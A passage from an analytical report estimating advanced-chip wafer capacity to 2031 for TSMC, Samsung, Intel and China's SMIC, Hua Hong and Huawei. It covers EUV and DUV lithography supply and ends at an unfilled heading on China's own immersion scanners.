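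Both companies have become stronger competitors since then. On TSMC's July 2026 call, an analyst pointed to Samsung's large profits from memory chips and Washington's support for Intel, and said several American companies were in talks with both companies. Wei replied that money and government help couldn't shorten the roughly five years it takes to choose a process, test a design on it and prepare the capacity. If Wei is right, switching in 2027 would have little effect on production before 2031. Customers who began testing Samsung's or Intel's processes earlier could move sooner.

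SEMI forecasts world capacity of 1.16 million advanced wafers a month in 2026. Subtracting TSMC's 590,000 and China's 20,000 leaves about 550,000 for Samsung and Intel. That would make the two together almost as large as TSMC at 7 nm and below, which seems too high. SEMI may be counting some lines at their planned size, or the revenue method may be underestimating TSMC's capacity at older nodes. The number of EUV machines provides a second check.

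### EUV machines as a shared limit

TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete for ASML's EUV machines with memory makers, which also use EUV in their newest products. ASML has raised its planned output repeatedly in 2026. In April, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 standard EUV machines during the year. By July, it expected to make about 65 and to increase its EUV revenue by about 45 percent. It also planned to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and was considering another 30 percent in 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* estimates that these plans would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

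In October ASML said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 still wouldn't fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to exceed the second 30 percent increase, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

TSMC sounded much less worried. In July, it said it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion because it works with toolmakers well in advance. By October it acknowledged that equipment was in short supply, but again pointed to its early planning. Both companies could be right if TSMC has secured the machines it needs and the EUV shortage mainly limits Samsung, Intel and the memory makers.

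ASML sold roughly 300 EUV machines from 2018 to 2025, according to its annual results, so the installed base should be around 365 by the end of 2026. AnandTech reported in 2020 that TSMC had half of the world's EUV machines. If TSMC still has half at the end of 2026, it will have about 180.

That figure makes it possible to check the wafer estimates above. Dylan Patel's assumptions, described in the previous section, give about 2,500 wafers a month for each machine at 3 nm, where a wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. A 5 nm wafer needs fewer. Silicon Matter's figures for N7+ imply that one EUV exposure replaces about two and a half DUV exposures, so the 30 to 40 that EUV replaced at N5 would correspond to about 14 EUV exposures. One machine could then support 3,500 wafers a month at 5 nm. If 2 nm needs as many exposures as 3 nm, TSMC would need:

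- 72 machines for 180,000 wafers at 3 nm
- 48 machines for 120,000 wafers at 2 nm
- 53 machines for 185,000 wafers at 5 nm

The total is 173 machines, close to the 180 that TSMC would have if it held half of the installed base. Several of the inputs are rough, so the match is partly luck, but it makes a much larger or smaller TSMC total less likely.

Samsung, Intel and the memory makers would have the other 185 or so. If memory takes half of these, about 90 machines remain for Samsung's and Intel's processors, enough for 225,000 to 320,000 wafers a month. As with China's scanners, this is a ceiling, because some of the machines do development work and Samsung may not have enough orders to keep all of its own busy. A reasonable central guess is 200,000 wafers a month at the 5 nm class and better, but it could easily be off by 50,000 either way.

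Newer EUV machines may support more wafers than Patel estimated. ASML rates its next model at 260 wafers an hour and has demonstrated a brighter light source that could allow about 330 by 2031, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Patel assumed 75 wafers an hour. A machine averaging half its 260 rating would support about 4,300 wafers a month at 3 nm instead of 2,500. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in fabs, so a forecast that counts only new machines could underestimate growth, although each new node may need more EUV exposures per wafer.

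### How much of the capacity goes to AI

TSMC's largest product category by revenue, high-performance computing, includes AI processors, PC and server processors, and networking chips. It brought in 68 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones brought in 21 percent. AI's share of revenue is larger than its share of wafers, because AI customers also pay for expensive packaging.

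Working back from the number of chips gives a much lower figure. Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million Nvidia AI chips in 2026, which would require 11.8 million good dies at two per chip. A wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 mm², and about 57 percent of them would work if the defect density were half what SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC. The chips would then need about 27,000 wafers a month, less than 5 percent of TSMC's capacity at 7 nm and better.

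TSMC also makes AI processors for other companies, including Google, Amazon and AMD. If they use as many wafers as Nvidia, AI processors take up about a tenth of this capacity. The ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centres might bring AI's share to a fifth. Phones probably use another fifth to a quarter, and PCs, ordinary servers and other products use the rest. A much larger share of Intel's output goes to PCs and servers. These shares are very approximate, but they suggest that AI still uses a minority of the advanced wafers.

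This leaves considerable room to shift production. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its AI revenue would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year over five years, and in July Wei said the outlook had strengthened further. If AI wafers grew by 55 percent a year and total capacity by 15 percent, an AI share of 10 percent in 2026 would reach about 25 percent in 2029. Price increases will account for some of the revenue growth, so the shift in wafers may be slower. Even so, US-aligned producers could expand AI output much faster than total wafer capacity, and a ratio based on wafers alone would not show this.

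### Other limits and the concentration in Taiwan

Building clean rooms is the slowest part of an expansion. Once a building is full, a company can add machines only by removing old ones or finishing another fab. This is partly why TSMC is converting 5 nm lines while its new 3 nm fabs are under construction. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide. Its plans for the next few years include 13 advanced-chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

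Electricity and labour also matter to TSMC's expansion. TSMC's management called Taiwan's power supply its first concern when analysts asked about infrastructure in January 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers to install equipment. Overseas fabs also cost more to run, and TSMC expects them to reduce its gross margin, currently about 66 percent, by three to four percentage points over the next several years. With a margin that high, the extra cost is unlikely to stop the expansion.

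Demand may be a more serious limit after 2028. Wei expects it to remain strong until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether it will dip before then. TSMC discounts what its customers tell it, since each is optimistic about its own sales, and sends teams to check whether data centres are being built and have power. This caution reduces the risk of a glut, but it also means TSMC could quickly slow projects that have no set dates.

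Taiwan's share of production is the largest risk to the forecast. All five 2 nm fabs now ramping up are there, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung, and TSMC won't make 3 nm chips in volume anywhere else until its 3 nm fab in Arizona opens in 2027. If Arizona's first fab makes about 30,000 wafers a month at the 5 nm class, Taiwan has about two-thirds of all US-aligned capacity at that class or better.

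An earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop much of this production at once. Without TSMC's Taiwanese fabs, US-aligned producers would still have around 400,000 wafers a month at the 7 nm class and better, about twenty times China's current output. But many of those wafers would come from Intel and Samsung, while Nvidia's chips and most other AI processors depend on TSMC, so AI compute would fall by a far larger share than wafer output. New fabs abroad will reduce the danger only slowly, because most of the plants TSMC is planning are in Taiwan. The company expects a significant share of its 2 nm capacity to be in the United States eventually, with Taiwan still its main base.

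### The combined total

At the end of 2026, the three companies' combined capacity at the 5 nm class and better would be about 685,000 wafers a month, with 485,000 at TSMC and 200,000 at Samsung and Intel together. Including 7 nm raises the total to perhaps 955,000. The addition is 105,000 at TSMC and about 165,000 from Samsung's and Intel's older lines, mostly Intel's. The 165,000 figure is a guess between zero and the 350,000 that SEMI's world total would imply.

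In the table, "committed" means existing capacity plus expansions for which TSMC has given a date or a growth rate. The wafer counts are estimates. The committed columns hold Samsung and Intel at their 2026 level and include no growth after 2028. The extrapolated columns assume that Samsung and Intel grow by 15 percent a year and that TSMC adds capacity for 100,000 wafers a month each year from 2029. Both sets of columns assume that 7 nm capacity slowly shrinks as companies convert the older lines.

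| End of year | 7 nm class and better, committed | 7 nm class and better, extrapolated | 5 nm class and better, committed | 5 nm class and better, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 960,000 | 960,000 | 690,000 | 690,000 |
| 2027 | 1,030,000 | 1,060,000 | 780,000 | 810,000 |
| 2028 | 1,100,000 | 1,170,000 | 860,000 | 930,000 |
| 2029 | 1,100,000 | 1,290,000 | 860,000 | 1,070,000 |
| 2030 | 1,100,000 | 1,420,000 | 860,000 | 1,210,000 |
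| 2031 | 1,100,000 | 1,560,000 | 860,000 | 1,360,000 |

*Installed capacity of TSMC, Samsung and Intel, in wafers per month.*

In 2025, SEMI forecast higher worldwide capacity for 7 nm and below, at 1.4 million wafers a month by 2028. That was before TSMC's latest spending increases, so the table may well be too low for the 7 nm class.

ASML could supply enough EUV machines for the extrapolated growth. Adding 670,000 wafers a month at the 5 nm class between 2026 and 2031 would take about 270 machines, if each supports 2,500 wafers a month. If ASML makes 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in each of the next four years, it will make 525 in total, leaving almost half for memory. If all 525 went to processors and none to memory, capacity at the 5 nm class could reach about 2 million wafers a month.

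## SMIC, Huawei and Hua Hong: capacity and plans

Estimates of China's advanced capacity for the same year differ by a factor of about three. An executive with direct knowledge of the matter told Nikkei Asia that SMIC doesn't describe any of its fabs as "advanced".

### The rival estimates

Nikkei Asia reported the lowest figure, fewer than 20,000 wafers, in February 2026. Two of its sources said China aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and one mentioned a target of another 500,000 by 2030. These are almost certainly monthly figures, though Nikkei Asia doesn't say so. At a 70 percent yield, 20,000 wafers a year would give Huawei only about 6 million phone processors, and it ships tens of millions of phones.

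SemiAnalysis's estimates are much higher. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this estimate conservative. The 45,000 figure that Tom's Hardware published appears to come from the same forecast, so it isn't independent support. UBS's estimate for 2027 is higher still, but it may include capacity for 22 nm and 28 nm chips, which are several generations older and much easier to make.

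Goldman Sachs forecast in August 2026 that Chinese demand for wafers at 7 nm and below would grow by 17 percent a year and reach 619,000 a month in 2035, according to 财新网's *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (2026). It expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow to 34 percent by then. If that means 34 percent of demand will go unmet, Chinese fabs will supply about 409,000 wafers a month. The growth rate implies that demand was about 129,000 a month in 2025, roughly three to six times what Nikkei Asia and SemiAnalysis think China could supply.

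| Source | What the figure covers | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | Output of all Chinese fabs at 10 nm and below | Fewer than 20,000 |
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | National targets | 100,000 in one to two years; another 500,000 by 2030 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
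| UBS | Advanced capacity, possibly including 22 nm and 28 nm | 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025; 150,000 to 160,000 at the end of 2027 |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Supply at 7 nm and below, implied by its forecasts | About 409,000 in 2035 |

Nikkei Asia's figure covers all of China and includes 10 nm chips, so it should be higher than SemiAnalysis's, but it isn't. The most likely explanation is that Nikkei's sources described output while SemiAnalysis estimated capacity, though one of the figures may be wrong.

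Huawei's chip needs fit the lower figure better. At the yields assumed earlier, 40 million phone processors and the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would together take about 14,000 to 17,000 wafers a month. That leaves a few thousand of Nikkei Asia's 20,000 for all other Chinese designers, which is consistent with their complaints of a shortage. SMIC could be processing many more wafers if its yields are worse than assumed.

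The national targets are less reliable than any of the estimates. Meeting both targets would give China 600,000 wafers a month by 2030, nearly 50 percent more than Goldman Sachs's forecast implies for 2035. Nikkei Asia itself doubts that China can expand so much under American export controls, and an executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC told the publication that very rapid expansion would be difficult.

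### SMIC's fabs and Hua Hong's new line

Liang Mong-Song, SMIC's co-chief executive, has been the top technical adviser on repeating its Shanghai production methods in Beijing, according to Nikkei Asia. SMIC also has a 300 mm fab in Shenzhen, but announced it in 2021 for 28 nm and older processes. A forecast of advanced capacity should exclude Shenzhen unless there is evidence that SMIC has converted the fab.

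Advanced chips are a small part of what SMIC makes. The company reports its capacity in 200 mm wafers, and at the end of September 2026 it could process the equivalent of 1,116,800 a month, based on 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this equals about 496,000 wafers of that size. Advanced capacity of 20,000 300 mm wafers a month would be 4 percent of the total, and 60,000 would be 12 percent.

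Sources cited by Reuters say Hua Hong can now also make 7 nm-class chips, but they expect it to reach only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. According to heise, Hua Hong could plausibly be using SMIC's process, which would fit the licensing that SemiAnalysis reported. The Chinese AI chip designer Biren plans to use Hua Hong's 7 nm-class line.

Several thousand wafers would add little to the national total in 2026. The new line matters more for later years, because a second large company can now build fabs and train engineers for the same process. Hua Hong's established business can also support the effort. Its revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, which its president attributed to AI demand, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). Very little of that revenue could have come from 7 nm chips, because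 the line was still small.

### Huawei's own fabs

Huawei's network of fabs is the hardest part of Chinese capacity to measure. Patel and colleagues describe a group of related companies that covers processors, memory, packaging and manufacturing tools. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion, 27 percent more than in 2023, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

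SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025. Patel and colleagues say this money is paying for fabs that work only for Huawei and employ its staff. They cite reports that these fabs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. Five months later, Nikkei Asia's sources described PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao as being at much earlier stages of development.

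Huawei's spending doesn't show how much advanced capacity it has. If each 1,000 wafers a month of 7 nm-class capacity costs $200 million, a round-number assumption, Huawei's purchases in 2024 would be enough for about 36,000 wafers a month if all the machines went into advanced processor fabs. But some went into making memory and older kinds of chip, and Huawei took others apart to copy them. Its fabs could therefore have anything from almost no advanced capacity to tens of thousands of wafers a month. The low end seems more likely for now because analysts haven't traced any chips to these fabs.

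### From N+2 to N+4

SMIC was shipping its first 7 nm-class process, N+1, by 2022, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Huawei used the next version, N+2, for three generations of phone processors from late 2023. N+3 appeared about two years after N+2, in the Kirin 9030.

A chip's logic consists largely of standard cells, small blocks of transistors that designers arrange in rows. SMIC reduced the height of these cells from 252 nm in its N+2 process to 228 nm in N+3, and the distance between neighbouring transistor gates from 63 nm to 57 nm. Each cell therefore takes up about 18 percent less area, so about 22 percent more cells fit in a given area.

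Huawei used this improvement to add processor cores, graphics units and on-chip memory to the Kirin 9030, while keeping the chip almost the same size as the Kirin 9020. This made the phone better but did not increase the number of processors on each wafer, as shrinking the chip would have done.

Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach the N5-level density they project for N+4 by reducing the cell height to 198 nm and the gate spacing to 54 nm. To connect the smaller cells, SMIC would probably have to use quadruple patterning on one or two more layers of wiring. Each change looks feasible, but Ahmad and Wagner expect the combination to be harder, slower and more expensive than the step from N+2 to N+3. Those two nodes were two years apart, so if N+4 takes longer, it won't arrive before 2028. China would have almost no 5 nm-class capacity until then, and probably not much for a year or two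 afterwards.

Huawei also plans to increase density by stacking processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. Its roadmap shows 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, more than two and a half times N+3's density. But Huawei calculates this figure by counting the transistors in every layer and dividing by the area of the package. Stacking could give Huawei faster chips, but a processor with two layers needs roughly twice as much silicon as a single-layer one of the same size, so each chip would use more wafer area.

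### The Kirin 9030 teardown

For their June 2026 teardown of the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner also took apart the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. They imaged thin slices of both chips with an electron microscope so they could compare the two processes using their own measurements.

The spacing between gates was 57 nm on both chips, and SMIC's cells were 5 percent shorter than TSMC's. N+3 is slightly denser than N6 when density is calculated from the areas of two common types of cell, with 60 percent of the weight given to a simple logic gate and 40 percent to a circuit that stores one bit. SMIC reached this density partly by placing each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor instead of beside it, which TSMC didn't do on N6.

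SMIC used quadruple patterning for its finest wires because they are too close together for double patterning. The equivalent wires on TSMC's N6 are about 40 nm apart and need only double patterning. SMIC used double patterning for the next two layers, the second of which is close to that method's limit. The trenches for the finest wires narrow more towards the bottom than those in the layers above, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute mainly to how tightly SMIC packed them.

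Density is a poor guide to performance, however. Huawei's fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores uses only 1 watt and is 20 percent faster on a test of integer arithmetic. Apple's design and TSMC's newer process each account for part of this difference.

### Yields on large AI dies

In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights accepts that N+3 works for phones but argues that it isn't viable for data-centre AI chips. It cites the limits of DUV, the newness of the process and the much larger size of AI dies, which it expects to lead to low yields. It suggests that China might continue anyway out of national pride.

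Huawei has already gone ahead with SMIC's N+3 process for its newest Ascend chips. TechInsights may still be right that these chips make little commercial sense, but Huawei can't buy the dies from TSMC, and a state that wants a domestic supply may accept yields that would make an ordinary product unprofitable.

Published yields are rare, and most are for N+2. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that nearly 40 percent of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. For a 665 mm² die, the size used in the Ascend 910C, a 40 percent yield corresponds to about 0.14 defects per square centimetre and a 20 percent yield to about 0.24. SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC's 7 nm process is also 0.14, and Epoch AI's illustration implies 0.26. Both figures may therefore be reasonable, for different stages of the same process.

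There is no comparable figure for N+3. If it began with the 0.24 defects that N+2 had a year before the Financial Times report, about 71 percent of phone dies would work, but only 38 percent of the 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950. Patel and colleagues also call SMIC's yields poor, but expect faster improvement than their forecast assumes. An improvement like the one on N+2 would raise the 400 mm² die's yield from 38 to 57 percent, giving Huawei 50 percent more working dies from the same wafers.

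### Checking the estimates against SMIC's results

SMIC's accounts don't separate advanced chips from older ones, but they can be used to set an upper limit on how many advanced wafers it could be making. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was a record $3.19 billion, 34 percent more than a year earlier, and utilisation rose to 97.3 percent. SMIC had also raised prices, so the growth in revenue overstates the growth in wafers. It had told customers to expect "fairer pricing", according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

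Much of the growth had little to do with AI processors. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reported that SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the stronger quarter to BCD chips, which manage electrical power, and to specialty memory and controllers. AI systems need all of these, but most can be made without 7 nm processes. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, similarly concluded from results for the first half of the year that Chinese foundries had shown they could fill their older fabs profitably, but that the gap at the leading edge remained.

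SMIC's high utilisation rate makes it harder to reconcile SemiAnalysis's figure for its capacity with Nikkei Asia's figure for its output. If only 2.7 percent of SMIC's capacity was idle, the idle part was equivalent to about 13,000 wafers a month at 300 mm. Even if all of it was in advanced fabs with capacity for 60,000 wafers a month, those fabs would have been processing about 47,000. However, SMIC estimates the capacity in this calculation itself and may leave out lines it is still testing. It also shipped about 7 percent fewer wafers than its reported capacity and utilisation suggest.

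Prices provide a separate check. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned an average of $1,008 for each 200 mm equivalent in the third quarter, or about $2,270 for the area of a 300 mm wafer. Advanced wafers cost far more than older ones, so the average depends on how many of them SMIC sells:

- average price = advanced share × advanced price + (1 − advanced share) × older price

SMIC doesn't publish what it charges for advanced wafers or for its other wafers. The table uses an assumed price of $10,000 for an advanced wafer, which is close to outside estimates of TSMC's 7 nm price, and three possible prices for the rest.

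| Price of an older wafer | Advanced share of wafers | Advanced wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 3% | 15,000 |
| $1,500 | 9% | 41,000 |
| $1,000 | 14% | 63,000 |

*SMIC's advanced output implied by its average price, in 300 mm wafers.*

These results are compatible with both Nikkei Asia's figure and SemiAnalysis's, so revenue doesn't show which is more accurate. Revenue is much better evidence against higher estimates. At $10,000 each, 100,000 advanced wafers a month would bring in $3 billion a quarter, almost all of SMIC's wafer revenue.

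SMIC took in about $440 million from phone chips in the third quarter, roughly 10 percent less than a year earlier. Even if all of this came from advanced processors, it would pay for fewer than 15,000 wafers a month at the same price. Revenue from AI processors is harder to identify because SMIC's accounts have no category for data centres.

The accounts also suggest how fast SMIC can expand. Its total capacity grew by the equivalent of about 9,000 300 mm wafers a month during the third quarter. At that pace, if all the growth were in advanced chips, SMIC would add 36,000 wafers a month of capacity each year. That is enough for the 15,000 to 20,000 a year in SemiAnalysis's forecast, but not for a rise from 20,000 to 100,000 within two years. SMIC could expand faster by converting older lines, but those are running near full capacity on chips that customers want.

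SMIC spent $2.93 billion on fabs and equipment in the second and third quarters, or $5.9 billion a year at that rate. At the assumed $200 million for each 1,000 wafers a month, adding 20,000 advanced wafers a month would cost $4 billion, about two-thirds of a year's spending. Adding 80,000 would cost $16 billion, nearly three years' spending. Analysts at the broker Caitong Securities forecast that SMIC's revenue will rise from $12.3 billion in 2026 to $16.2 billion in 2028, according to *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026). Selling another 80,000 advanced wafers a month would bring in $9.6 billion a year, two and a half times the increase they forecast.

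SMIC could also be funding expansion that its own figures leave out. It put $2.26 billion into associated companies over the same two quarters without saying which ones, according to 凤凰网. Some of its associates are investment funds, but if any of the money went into fabs that SMIC doesn't control, its capacity and sales figures would not include their wafers.

Higher spending may not add capacity quickly. Goldman Sachs now expects capital spending by China's chip industry to reach $82 billion in 2030, 79 percent more than it forecast a year earlier (东方财富网, *高盛上调预测：2030年中国芯片业资本开支将达820亿美元*, 2026). But some equipment now takes more than 24 months to reach SMIC after it is ordered (Pan and Baptista, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*, 2026). A machine ordered in November 2026 with that delay would arrive in late 2028 and might not produce many wafers until 2029. Much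 of SMIC's capacity in 2028 therefore depends on machines it has already bought or ordered.

### Competition for the same lines

Liang and Li count 15 companies trying to get SMIC's 7 nm capacity. Nikkei Asia's sources place Sugon, Moore Threads and MetaX behind Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba in the queue. Donnie Teng, an analyst at Nomura Securities, told Nikkei Asia that many of these companies were starting trial production at SMIC. Each new design needs its own masks and test wafers, so new customers use capacity before SMIC makes any chips they can sell.

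Huawei's AI chips also compete with its phone processors for SMIC's wafers. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer can provide about 320 working phone processors or enough dies for about 25 Ascend 950s. An Ascend therefore has to be worth about 13 phone processors to justify its share of the wafer. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascends a fairly small share of its capacity because phone processors made better business sense. Higher yields on large dies or an order from Beijing would change this calculation.

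Switching production from phone chips to AI chips could be much faster than building a new fab. Patel and colleagues point out that other Chinese phone brands, such as Oppo and Xiaomi, can still get processors made by TSMC, so China would have phones even if Huawei gave up some of its own production. If Huawei moved 5,000 wafers a month from phones to the Ascend 950, it could make about 1.5 million more of them a year, provided it had the memory, but it would lose nearly 20 million phone processors.

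As demand for phone chips has weakened in 2026, SMIC has been moving capacity from phone chips and some consumer products to specialty memory and BCD chips, according to *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026). These are mostly made on older lines, which SMIC can't simply reassign to 7 nm processors, so the weaker demand hasn't necessarily freed capacity for those processors. The specialty chips do sell at good prices, which gives SMIC a commercial reason to keep investing in older processes.

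New fabs at Hua Hong and Huawei would ease competition for SMIC's capacity. Biren plans to use Hua Hong, which would leave one fewer customer waiting for SMIC. Patel and colleagues expect that Huawei's own fabs would free capacity at SMIC for Cambricon, which is popular with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. As these fabs grow, Huawei's share of Chinese AI chips may fall even while its output rises. A forecast based only on Huawei's Ascend chips would then miss a growing share of China's production.

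### China's combined total to 2031

A reasonable range for China's installed capacity at the 7 nm class and better at the end of 2026 is 25,000 to 65,000 wafers a month. The low end is Nikkei Asia's output figure plus a little growth and a few thousand wafers for Hua Hong. The high end is SemiAnalysis's 60,000 for SMIC plus Hua Hong's capacity. The central estimate is the midpoint, 45,000, which is close to the capacity implied by SMIC's average price if its older wafers sell for $1,500.

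The table extends each figure at a constant growth rate to the 409,000 wafers a month that Goldman Sachs's forecast implies for 2035. It doesn't yet account for how many lithography machines China can obtain.

| End of year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25,000 | 45,000 | 65,000 |
| 2027 | 35,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| 2028 | 45,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| 2029 | 65,000 | 95,000 | 120,000 |
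| 2030 | 85,000 | 120,000 | 145,000 |
| 2031 | 120,000 | 155,000 | 180,000 |

*China's installed capacity at the 7 nm class and better, in wafers per month.*

The range narrows over time only because all three paths end at Goldman Sachs's figure for 2035, which could be far off. Growth is also unlikely to be so smooth. Long waits for equipment could hold it back until 2028, and the Huawei and Hua Hong fabs might then add capacity in large steps. Even the high path reaches 100,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2028, almost a year after the latest date Nikkei Asia's sources gave for China's target.

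## China's supply of lithography machines

By the end of 2026, China will probably have more than 300 immersion DUV scanners, nearly all from ASML. Even the high path to 2031 in the previous section would need fewer than 100. The number of scanners is therefore unlikely to limit China's 7 nm-class output over the next few years, as long as the fabs that need them can get them and keep them running. China has also started making its own immersion scanners and has built a prototype EUV machine, but neither is likely to add much to its advanced output before 2031.

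### How many machines China has imported

Some published figures are much larger. ASML's China president, Shen Bo, said in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) that the company would have nearly 1,400 machines there by the end of that year. That total includes metrology machines, which measure patterns instead of printing them, and may include machines delivered as far back as 1988, when ASML made its first delivery to China. Some reports also mistook a figure of 600 from Shen's interview for the number of DUV machines in China. According to a correction in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, 600 was ASML's target for yearly production worldwide.

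The best public evidence is in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from ASML and four other toolmakers. The report gives China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold in each year from 2022 to 2024. Multiplying that share by the worldwide total in ASML's annual results gives the number that went to China.

| Year | Immersion machines sold by ASML | China's share | Machines to China |
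|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 26% | 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | 56 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | 90 |
| 2025 | about 130 | about 60% | about 80 |
| 2026 | about 130 | about 50% | about 65 |

*The figures for China in 2025 and 2026 are estimates from ASML's revenue.*

The AI Futures Project put China's imports at about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. These must be immersion machines, because the same committee data imply that ASML sold China about 545 lithography machines of all kinds in 2022 to 2024 alone. The estimate also fits well with the 167 in the table for those three years.

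China accounted for 41 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2024 and, by less certain estimates, 33 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. ASML warned in October 2025 that its Chinese sales would fall significantly, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip 'signficantly' in 2026* (2025). ASML attributed the earlier boom to a backlog from Chinese customers it had "underserved" before 2022, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

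China's share of ASML's sales has fallen faster than its purchases, because ASML's sales to everyone else have been growing quickly. China bought about €8.9 billion of machines in 2024 and €8.1 billion in 2025. ASML's July forecast for its total sales implies that China will buy about €6.6 billion in 2026. If immersion machines make up the same share of China's purchases as in 2024, these figures imply about 80 immersion machines in 2025 and 65 in 2026.

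Adding these to the 180 gives about 325 immersion machines since 2021, plus an unknown number of older ones. This is consistent with *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), which puts China's DUV fleet at "several hundred". But some machines are in foreign-owned plants, such as SK hynix's memory fab in Wuxi, and wouldn't normally be available to Chinese chipmakers.

### Which machines can make advanced chips

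Nearly all the immersion machines China has bought since 2021 can probably be used to make 7 nm-class chips. TSMC's first 7 nm processes show that immersion multipatterning can work at this node, and the House committee says even ASML's older NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips, though less efficiently. ASML's own descriptions suggest a stricter limit. It markets the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i for the most demanding immersion work, while its *DUV lithography systems* describes a version of the NXT:1980 series as suitable for "mid-critical layers", which suggests that it can't make advanced chips.

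The newer models matter more for SMIC's 5 nm-class N+4 process because they align patterns more accurately. The Dutch government restricted their export to China in late 2023. China's orders for the 2050i and 2100i then dropped to zero, while its orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. If all 90 machines in 2024 were 1980i models, about 30 of the 56 in 2023 were too, leaving about 25 newer ones. Counting every machine from 2022 as a newer model would bring the total for 2022 and 2023 to at most about 45.

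If each scanner runs at 60 percent of its rated speed and a 5 nm-class wafer needs 58 passes, as estimated earlier, 45 machines could support about 84,000 wafers a month. SMIC could stretch the newer machines further by using its 1980i machines for the coarser layers, but it also has to share the newer ones with memory makers. The stock of newer machines could therefore limit N+4 production even while China has plenty of scanners overall.

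### What the machines are doing

China's advanced fabs seem to need only a small part of this fleet. If each wafer needs 34 passes and the scanners run at 60 percent of their rated speed, Nikkei Asia's figure of 20,000 wafers a month would take about six scanners, and the previous section's central estimate of 45,000 would take 14.

Memory production takes many more immersion scanners. CXMT should reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If each wafer needs an assumed 15 to 20 immersion passes, CXMT would use about 50 to 65 scanners. Older processors, from roughly the 28 nm generation on, also need some immersion layers. At ten passes each, half a million of these wafers a month would take fewer than 50 scanners.

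This adds up to at most 130 machines, well under half of the fleet. Fabs may run their scanners more slowly than assumed here, and some machines are in development lines or in fabs that are still filling up. Stockpiling is another likely explanation for the remainder. According to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), once such machines are in China, their owners either store them or divert them to more advanced lines. American rules require a licence to send a 1980i to SMIC's most advanced fabs, but ASML can sell the same machine to a Chinese company making older chips.

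The surplus is large enough to support every path in the previous section. At 34 passes per wafer, the central figure of 155,000 wafers a month at the end of 2031 would need about 49 scanners. Even if every wafer used N+4 and took 58 passes, the high figure of 180,000 would need 96. China's reported target of 600,000 wafers a month by 2030 would need between 190 and 320, which would take most or all of the country's immersion machines away from memory and older chips.

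Scanners also wear out, and Chinese engineers have taken some apart to copy them or salvage their parts. If China imported nothing after 2026 and lost 5 percent of its machines every year, about 250 of the 325 would remain at the end of 2031. Losses would probably be higher without ASML's maintenance. ASML still runs a repair centre in Beijing, but its former chief executive Peter Wennink has said the company can't use export-controlled American spare parts on Chinese machines. Tom's Hardware reports that some Chinese fabs have turned to independent engineers and grey-market parts for their older scanners.

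### China's first immersion scanners

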